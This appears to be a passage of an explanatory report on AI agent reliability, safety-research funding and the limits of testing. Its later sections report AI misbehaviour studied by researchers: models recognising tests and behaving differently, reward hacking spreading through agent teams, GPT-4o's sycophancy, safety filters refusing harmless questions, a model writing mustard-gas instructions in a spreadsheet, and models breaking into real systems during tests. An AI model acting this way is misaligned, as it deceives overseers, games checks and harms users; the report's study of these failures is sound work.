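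Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of other people are already building those systems, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. Christiano argues from a similar premise that a safety researcher does little harm by making an advance first if others would have made it anyway. Both views can be right, because work that would happen anyway is a poor use of safety funding even if it isn't dangerous.

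The test is harder to apply to effects that nobody can measure yet. Hendrycks and Mazeika supply a checklist for such cases, but researchers fill it in for their own work. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes a completed copy, which concludes that the work promotes safety more than it hinders it. Few completed checklists are likely to conclude the opposite. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* complains more generally that such reasoning can justify any verdict, because most of the benefits it relies on haven't happened yet.

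A funder can at least decide for itself what counts as safety research, rather than leave that to applicants. The US National Science Foundation did so in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a grant programme supported by Open Philanthropy. According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, the call excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

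The *Singapore Consensus* has a looser criterion. It covers technical research on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and the word "merely" means that research that does both also qualifies. This criterion is sensible for a list of topics that rival companies and countries have to agree on, but it would be a weak way to enforce a spending pledge, because a developer can describe almost any product improvement as making AI more trustworthy.

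In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo doubts that anyone can sort research by its consequences, because important discoveries tend to be useful in many ways and researchers disagree about which consequences are good. He would sort it by the kind of work instead, favouring research on a model's worst behaviour over its average behaviour, and research on what happens inside a model over research on its outputs alone. The kind of work is easier to judge from a proposal than its consequences are, although Ngo accepts that the placing of any one field is subjective.

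### Three projects

Consider first a method that improves an agent's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form it is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = E[(*p* − *c*)²] + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *c* is the confidence the agent states, *p* is how often it is right when it states that confidence, and E is the average over all its answers. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one invoice agent is right 90 per cent of the time and always says it is 90 per cent sure. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. Another agent is right 95 per cent of the time and always says it is certain. It gets a better score, 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05, even though its stated confidence doesn't help a clerk find the mistakes.

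Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 0.96 for the Brier score, but only 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone. A method that improves calibration and leaves accuracy unchanged passes Hendrycks and Mazeika's test and fits easily within the Singapore scope. There is also some reason to think developers would not otherwise have done this work, because calibration was worse in the chat models than in the base models, which had not had chat training.

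A shared standard for agents' logs would specify what every agent has to record about its actions, so that an auditor could read the logs of any company's agent. It would not change any capability benchmark, so it seems easy to tell apart from capability research. Showing that it improves safety is harder, because few benchmarks measure how quickly an auditor finds a wrong payment. A funder who insisted on a benchmark result might therefore reject one of the most useful projects on the list. A developer could also use the logs as training data for a better agent, but that benefit is incidental, and no single company has much reason to pay for a standard that all its rivals can use.

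The hardest case is scalable oversight, which means supervising models that are stronger than their supervisors. It clearly fits the Singapore scope. But *Safetywashing* reports that scores on two datasets used to study it correlate with capability at 0.78 and 0.89, which makes it look like capability research. Those scores measure how well models answer the questions by themselves, not whether a weak supervisor can catch a strong model's mistakes. A fairer test would keep both models fixed and count how many more mistakes the supervisor catches with the new method than without it.

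A method could pass that test and still advance capability. Ngo mentions critic models that found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Finding such errors is a form of oversight, and it also lets developers remove them and train the next model on better data. A funder could reasonably support this work, but should expect developers to pay for much of it.

### Must useful systems be reliable anyway?

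Some people think the distinction is artificial. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that researchers often define an aligned system as one that does what its user intends. Users intend a chess program to win, so a program that wins more often is both better aligned and more capable. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* encourages researchers to look for projects that advance both. On this view, nobody will buy an invoice agent that pays the wrong people, so companies will make their agents reliable to sell them.

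Christiano also argues that safety researchers who avoided everything useful would never learn how to make their ideas work in real systems, and would be badly prepared when it mattered. This is a good reason not to insist that safety research have no effect on capability.

The commercial argument has not held up as well. Rabanser and colleagues compared models released over 24 months and found that overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, a test of general assistants. The study predates this year's strongest models, which may have done better. But companies were buying agents throughout that period, so an agent can evidently be useful enough to sell without being very reliable.

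Buyers mostly see a system's average performance, from which they can learn little about rare failures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives the example of a system that scores 99.9 per cent on a benchmark, where a safety claim depends on the remaining 0.1 per cent. Ngo compares the situation with computer security. Ideally, every programmer would write secure software, but in practice security takes different skills and usually suffers unless it is some team's main job.

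The objection is therefore strongest for faults that customers notice, such as misread invoices. It is much weaker for an agent that handles invoices well for years and then obeys an instruction a fraudster hid in one.

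## Why do capable systems still fail unpredictably, and how is reliability measured?

An agent can be almost certain to succeed at a task at least once in several tries and still be unlikely to succeed every time. If it books a particular invoice correctly 80 per cent of the time and its tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in eight tries (pass@8) is 1 − 0.2⁸, or more than 99.999 per cent. The chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent.

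Small error rates also compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. To finish 95 per cent of such tasks, it needs to get about 99.95 per cent of steps right (0.95 to the power of 1/100), which means making about one-twentieth as many errors.

### Errors that repeat and errors that get repaired

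These calculations assume that errors are independent, but they usually aren't. If an agent always fails on the same fifth of invoices and processes the rest correctly, as the agent described earlier failed on every Polish invoice, it gets 80 per cent of invoices right on all eight attempts, not 17 per cent, and retrying the failed ones never helps.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, 20 times. They checked what the agent had changed in the company's records, because many failed runs ended without any sign of trouble. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 per cent of single tries and completed 47.5 per cent of the tasks all 20 times. If tries were independent and all tasks equally hard, it would have completed only about 0.03 per cent of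 them all 20 times, so there must be many tasks that Opus 5 almost always gets right. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4 per cent of single tries, only nine points fewer, but completed just 17.6 per cent of the tasks all 20 times.

Correcting mistakes along the way can make agents much more reliable on long tasks. If a check corrects 19 out of 20 mistakes before they do any damage, an agent with 99 per cent accuracy per step performs like one with 99.95 per cent. Agents seem to be poor at correcting their own mistakes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents rarely recovered after a first error, and that their average accuracy fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a long run to 44 per cent in the last third.

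Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, plots agents' success rates against the time a person would need for each task. Ord suggested in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per minute explained the results well. Under that model, an agent that finishes half of all one-hour tasks would finish a quarter of two-hour tasks. Later analyses appeared to show the risk falling as a task went on, and Ord changed his view.

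Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a curve cannot support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk, and the agent fails at half of the remaining risky tasks each hour. It fails at 25 per cent of tasks in the first hour but 17 per cent of the remaining tasks in the second, because half the risky tasks have already failed, not because any task has become safer. In Zhao's experiments, two open models did worse on the same opening steps when the task had twice as many steps. A company therefore can't safely predict an agent's performance on long tasks from its record on short ones.

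### Measuring how agents fail

Rabanser and colleagues turned their broad definition of reliability, given earlier, into twelve measures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

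They ran each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where possible. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail a fifth of the time. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

The table compares the least and most accurate agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

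| Measure | How to calculate it | Least accurate agent (16.7% of tasks) | Most accurate agent (80.0% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of outcome | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of tries at a task that succeed, averaged over tasks | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Robustness to rewording | Accuracy with reworded instructions divided by accuracy with the original ones, capped at 1 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36 | 0.80 |
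| Discrimination | Take every pair of one success and one failure, and count how often the agent was more confident about the success | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Mildness of violations | 1 minus the average severity of violations, where a minor one counts 0.25 and the worst kind counts 1 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

An agent that always fails at a task gets full marks for consistency, because people can plan around a predictable failure. This is why the least accurate agent scores so well on this measure. The agent with the lowest score, 0.55, is right about half the time.

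The most worrying scores in the table are for discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. An agent that picked its confidence at random would score 0.5, and even the most accurate agent scores close to that. Its calibration is much better, so its confidence roughly matches how often it succeeds overall but is a poor guide to which tasks it fails.

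Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score, which ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. About three-quarters of the difference between the lowest and highest scores comes from predictability. They measure predictability with the Brier score, which also improves with accuracy, so some of the apparent gain in reliability is a gain in accuracy. This strengthens their conclusion that reliability has improved slowly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

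An early version of the study gave a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results, and some agents had been finding GAIA's answers online. The team corrected both problems before publishing the final results. The results are still limited, because the team used only two benchmarks and ran each agent on only one scaffold per benchmark.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Newer models than these still get simple questions wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as the names or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated the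 chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, giving 16 correct answers out of 16.

This is a strict standard. One wrong answer in a model's 24 tries at a family lowers its score for that family from 1 to 1/3, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries out of six avoid the mistake.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure, which requires every answer to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on the stricter measure, with 92.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind it on a single try, but 29 points behind on the stricter measure.

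If mistakes fell at random, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get all 16 right about 61 per cent of the time. The leading models did better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly, and the rest from questions it only sometimes got right. When one of the top 12 models made mistakes in a family of four questions, they were usually all on one question, so a tester who tried only the other three would have seen no sign of a problem.

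Errors in reading images made up 73 per cent of wrong answers. Most of these errors involved misjudging positions or directions, or miscounting objects. This matters for an invoice agent that works from scans, though Kelly and colleagues did not test invoices.

The results overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working alone with pen and paper answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' scores on the whole test. Nobody measured how often a person would get 16 out of 16.

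### Why capable models slip

One explanation is that training rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three tries. Pre-training teaches a model to produce plausible text, which works well for spelling but not for birthdays, because spelling follows patterns and birthdays don't. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives, even if the text contains no errors.

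Developers could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from a guess and none from abstaining. If a wrong answer lost three points, the expected score from guessing would be *p* − 3(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right, so guessing would beat abstaining only when *p* is greater than 0.75. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few tests of honesty would leave the others rewarding guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar incentive in training on human preferences, because people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

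*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a more pessimistic account, based on a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof limits which questions a model can answer correctly, but a model can still respond "I don't know" to others. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always gave this response would make no errors, though it would be useless.

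Models are also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, so an agent can complete a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday. Even with deliberate randomness switched off, small differences in rounding or server load can change a model's output, and an agent may then base its next steps on it. On GAIA, slightly rewording a task could similarly lead an agent to adopt a different search strategy, and the misunderstanding then grew with each step. In Zhao's experiments, longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single reason the same steps became harder.

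Different models often share a weakness, especially in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that all eight models tested failed the same 16 per cent of its visual questions in all three runs. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), when five or more models failed at a task, typically 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason. A company that has a second model check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

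### Doubt, novelty and damage

The obvious way to manage an imperfect agent is to have it pass doubtful cases to a person. This depends on discrimination, the ability to distinguish tasks it will probably get right from those it will probably get wrong. Current agents are weakest at this. On τ-bench, most models were no more accurate on their highest-confidence tasks than on tasks picked at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

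Rabanser and colleagues relied on the agents' self-reported confidence because customers usually cannot inspect the internal workings of commercial models, but there may be better signals. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Declining to answer can also lower a model's score. In *Humanity's First Exam*, safety filters stopped Claude Opus 5.5 from answering 1.6 per cent of the time, on harmless questions, and this lowered its strict score by 4.4 points.

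An agent should be most cautious with unfamiliar inputs, but it has to recognise them first. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues studied, the model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after someone had changed the key detail. An agent could make the same mistake with an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's but lists a different bank account. Older engineering fields deal with unfamiliar inputs partly by specifying the conditions in which a system may operate, but nobody can list those conditions for an agent that might encounter any web page or instruction.

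Limiting the severity of errors is a separate problem. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, in 12 per cent of tasks scores 1 − 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.97. An agent that commits the worst kind, with a severity of 1, in 3 per cent of tasks also scores 1 − 0.03 × 1 = 0.97. The same score can therefore describe frequent minor violations or rarer severe ones. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further and recommends keeping all the measures separate, with minimum scores fixed before testing begins.

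Recent models break rules much less often, and serious violations are rare, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and no feasible number of trial runs could show that an agent meets such a standard. A firm limit on damage is easier to set outside the model. For example, if the bank refuses any payment above £5,000, no single mistaken payment can cost more than that.

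### Is scale closing the gap?

A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, so enough progress in capability would solve much of the problem. Some recent progress has been fast. On the 16-out-of-16 measure, scores rose from 83.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Longer reasoning also helps, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 63.1 to 80.5 per cent.

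In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that agents would reach full reliability in three years if their trend continued in a straight line. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. They think agents that work alone in high-stakes settings would need between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent accuracy before the pattern of their failures stopped mattering.

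Other evidence suggests that scale helps unevenly. Longer reasoning added 42 points to Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3 to its vision score. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models that predate this autumn on visual tasks such as counting the regions in a picture. The best model solved 10.6 per cent, while people averaged 96.1 per cent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports that larger open models made fewer errors per step, but with diminishing returns. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cautions that the growing length of tasks AI can complete is a trend in capability across generations of models, and does not show how reliability scales within any one of them.

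Neither of the two main studies tested this autumn's best models as agents. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents but did not include those models, which Kelly and colleagues tested only on single questions.

How often agents fail also depends on the tasks companies give them. For a fixed job, such as booking ordinary invoices, larger models will probably make failures rare enough to tolerate. But companies tend to give better agents longer tasks. To complete 95 per cent of 1,000-step tasks, an agent has to get 99.995 per cent of steps right, compared with 99.95 per cent for 100-step tasks. If agents make a tenth as many errors per step but companies give them tasks ten times as long, about as many tasks will fail as before.

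## What can tests show about an AI system, and what can they not?

A single success in a test proves that an AI agent can do something. Proving that it will not do something is much harder. If a company tries its invoice agent on 500 invoices and sees no mistakes, what it has learned depends on how many trials it ran, whether they measured the right thing, whether the agent behaved as it would in real use, and how closely real use will resemble the trials.

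### Failures too rare to see

Suppose the agent fails at an unknown rate *p*, and the company runs *n* independent trials. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

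After 500 clean trials, the company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent gets fewer than 0.6 per cent of invoices wrong. If the agent processes a million invoices a year, that allows up to 6,000 mistakes. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company needs about three million clean trials. A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 4.7 million trials. Strictly, it also has to repeat the trials whenever the developer updates the model.

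Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied this to aircraft software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). To show by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is about *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a year without a failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore only about one-half. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that adding other evidence, such as experience with similar products, could not support claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

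Driverless cars are a more recent example. When Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation wrote *Driving to Safety* (2016), American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars, driving day and night, more than 12 years. Fortune reported in November that Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. The company found that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

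The finding about injuries has stronger statistical support than any claim about deaths, because injuries are far more common. At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car, although a human driver caused it. If that crash counts, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo drove most of its miles while carrying passengers, so it gathered much of the evidence that its cars were safe enough for public use after that use had begun.

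Software is easier to test than cars. At ten pence a trial, three million trials of an invoice agent would cost £300,000. But the rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real work. Kelly and colleagues found that models' mistakes cluster on particular questions, so running the same 500 invoices 6,000 times each would reveal little about other invoices.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from fewer trials. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might still answer it one time in 10,000. The researchers estimate the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each request, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability the model assigns to a particular answer. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

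These highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of requests increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one request in *n* exceeds. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by roughly the same factor. If *Q* is 10⁻⁸ for 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000, the exponent has halved, so *Q* should be about 10⁻² for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 requests and saw nothing go wrong could predict trouble at 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

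They tried this on requests for help with making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000 requests, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, about a third of forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

The method replaces millions of trials with an assumption that the trend continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this assumption for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but popular models answer billions of requests. They also drew the test requests and the deployment requests from the same source. Real attackers change their requests when the old ones fail, so a forecast based on earlier requests may be too low.

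### Tests that measure the wrong thing

More trials don't help if a test has poor validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About a fifth of the benchmarks had no definition of what they measured, and nearly half of the definitions given were for contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, and about half had no evidence of validity.

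One common weakness is the choice of questions. More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever material was easy to get. For example, AIME is a mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles large, awkward numbers. A company makes the same mistake if it tests its invoice agent on the tidy examples in an accounting textbook.

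Another weakness is that a task may require several skills. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its creators describe as a test of informal reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill was missing. Right answers can also mislead. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because GSM8K questions had got into their training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want people to be more careful about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

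The review recommends that benchmark designers define what they want to measure, test separately any other skills the questions require, sample questions systematically, keep some questions secret, and study the errors models make. It covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies did not publish at these conferences, so current practice may be better or worse than it found. When two reviewers judged the same benchmark, they agreed only moderately.

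*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies a statistical check from psychology. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate with each other, and less strongly with scores for other abilities. The second condition is hard to meet because Ren and colleagues found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others.

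Tests with poor validity can miss even a common fault. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions.

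Within two days of completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it restored the old version. It believes the problem came from a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, which probably weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A larger user trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The expert testers' vague unease was better evidence, even though it was not quantified. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. Acting on testers' judgement helps with other flaws they can sense, but the new tests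 can detect only sycophancy.

### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a problem even for a test with well-chosen tasks. Suppose an invoice agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 5 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests in five. The company will measure a rate of 1 per cent. Running more trials will make the company more confident in that figure without correcting it. A test can also overestimate bad behaviour if a model behaves badly because it believes that nothing in the test is real. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, models broke into real companies' systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation.

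*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests. The researchers showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked which were tests. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

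Small choices in such a study can change the result. Every model used as a judge, whichever company made it, found records of real use more genuine when Claude models had produced them. A study that takes its real conversations mostly from one family of models may therefore rank the judges wrongly. Li and colleagues correct for this and choose the most revealing questions for each judge separately. But their scores show only what a model can work out when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on its suspicions.

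One way to study unprompted suspicion is to read what the model writes while it works, but this can mislead. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document that accompanied the model, Anthropic includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that it may be in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
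| Picks out the test when shown one test and one real conversation | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests least often but was best at recognising them, so anyone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the problem was going away.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, ran into the same problem with early versions of Opus 4.6, which it received on 24 and 26 January 2026. Its preliminary tests showed no serious misbehaviour, but the model often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo decided it could learn little without long further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. In their joint summary, Apollo and Anthropic warn readers not to treat the tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Opus 4.6 often mentioned being tested in Apollo's tests but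 rarely did in the Institute's, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the test.

*SayDo* (2026), a November study of models that control simulated robots, included hazardous tasks in which the model's reasoning was visible. On these tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the runs where it seemed to suspect a test and 39 per cent of the others. The difference is consistent with the concern that tests make models look safer than they are, but the more obviously dangerous tasks may have caused both the suspicion and the caution. Suspicion also does not always change what a model does. In one run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

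A model's behaviour in a test may depend more on what it thinks the test is for than on whether it suspects it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to the belief that a test is about capabilities. If so, reducing a model's overall suspicion may not give researchers a truer picture of its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks should specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

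Researchers have two main ways to reduce the problem. One is to make tests more realistic. A company that already uses an invoice agent is well placed to do this, because it can run a new version on current, real invoices without making the payments. The other is to alter the model's internal activity so that it behaves as if it were in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues in which such a change made a model act more as it would outside a test. But customers will not use the altered model, and the alteration may change other behaviour too. The problem remains unsolved in late 2026. None of these studies offers a test that the best models cannot recognise, and newer models are generally better at recognising tests than older ones.

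### The worst case found so far

If testers get a model to do something harmful, they know that its worst behaviour is at least that bad, but not whether it could be worse. Estimates of the worst case therefore tend to be too optimistic, and may quickly turn out to be wrong when the model is tested in a new setting. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused ordinary direct requests to make controlled substances. But in a small trial where it operated a desktop computer, it filled in a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a similar weakness that mostly didn't show up in the usual text-based tests.

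Testers can narrow the gap by making the test harsher than real use. They can test the model without its safeguards, which shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. They can also use software to search for prompts that produce the worst behaviour, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Jones and colleagues point out that prompt searches can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice and still miss something more likely. A harsh test that finds nothing is reassuring only about the kinds of attack the testers tried.

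### From one agent to a team

Most tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents in total, on whether cheating spreads in such teams. That total counts an agent more than once if it worked through several rounds.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One of the tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required. In team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates'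 code, usually labelled to show whether the system had accepted it.

The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
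| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw its verdicts cheated anyway, perhaps because they could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test.

Even in teams with an empty record, where agents had no example of cheating to follow, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this mostly to one sentence telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Single agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. A company that tested agents one by one, without this sentence, would have badly underestimated how often its teams would cheat.

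Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent after one round to 30 per cent after four. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after four rounds was 12 per cent. In a separate team experiment, warnings worked much less well if the record showed the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label.

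The effect varied between models. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating did not always last. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

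These experiments show that a test of one agent can be a very poor guide to how a team will behave. They do not show how often real teams cheat, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass. Honest invoice agents can usually finish their work, so they have less reason to copy a shortcut. A company that uses a team of them should still test the team together, with the shared notes and approval messages the agents will see at work.

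### What outside testers need

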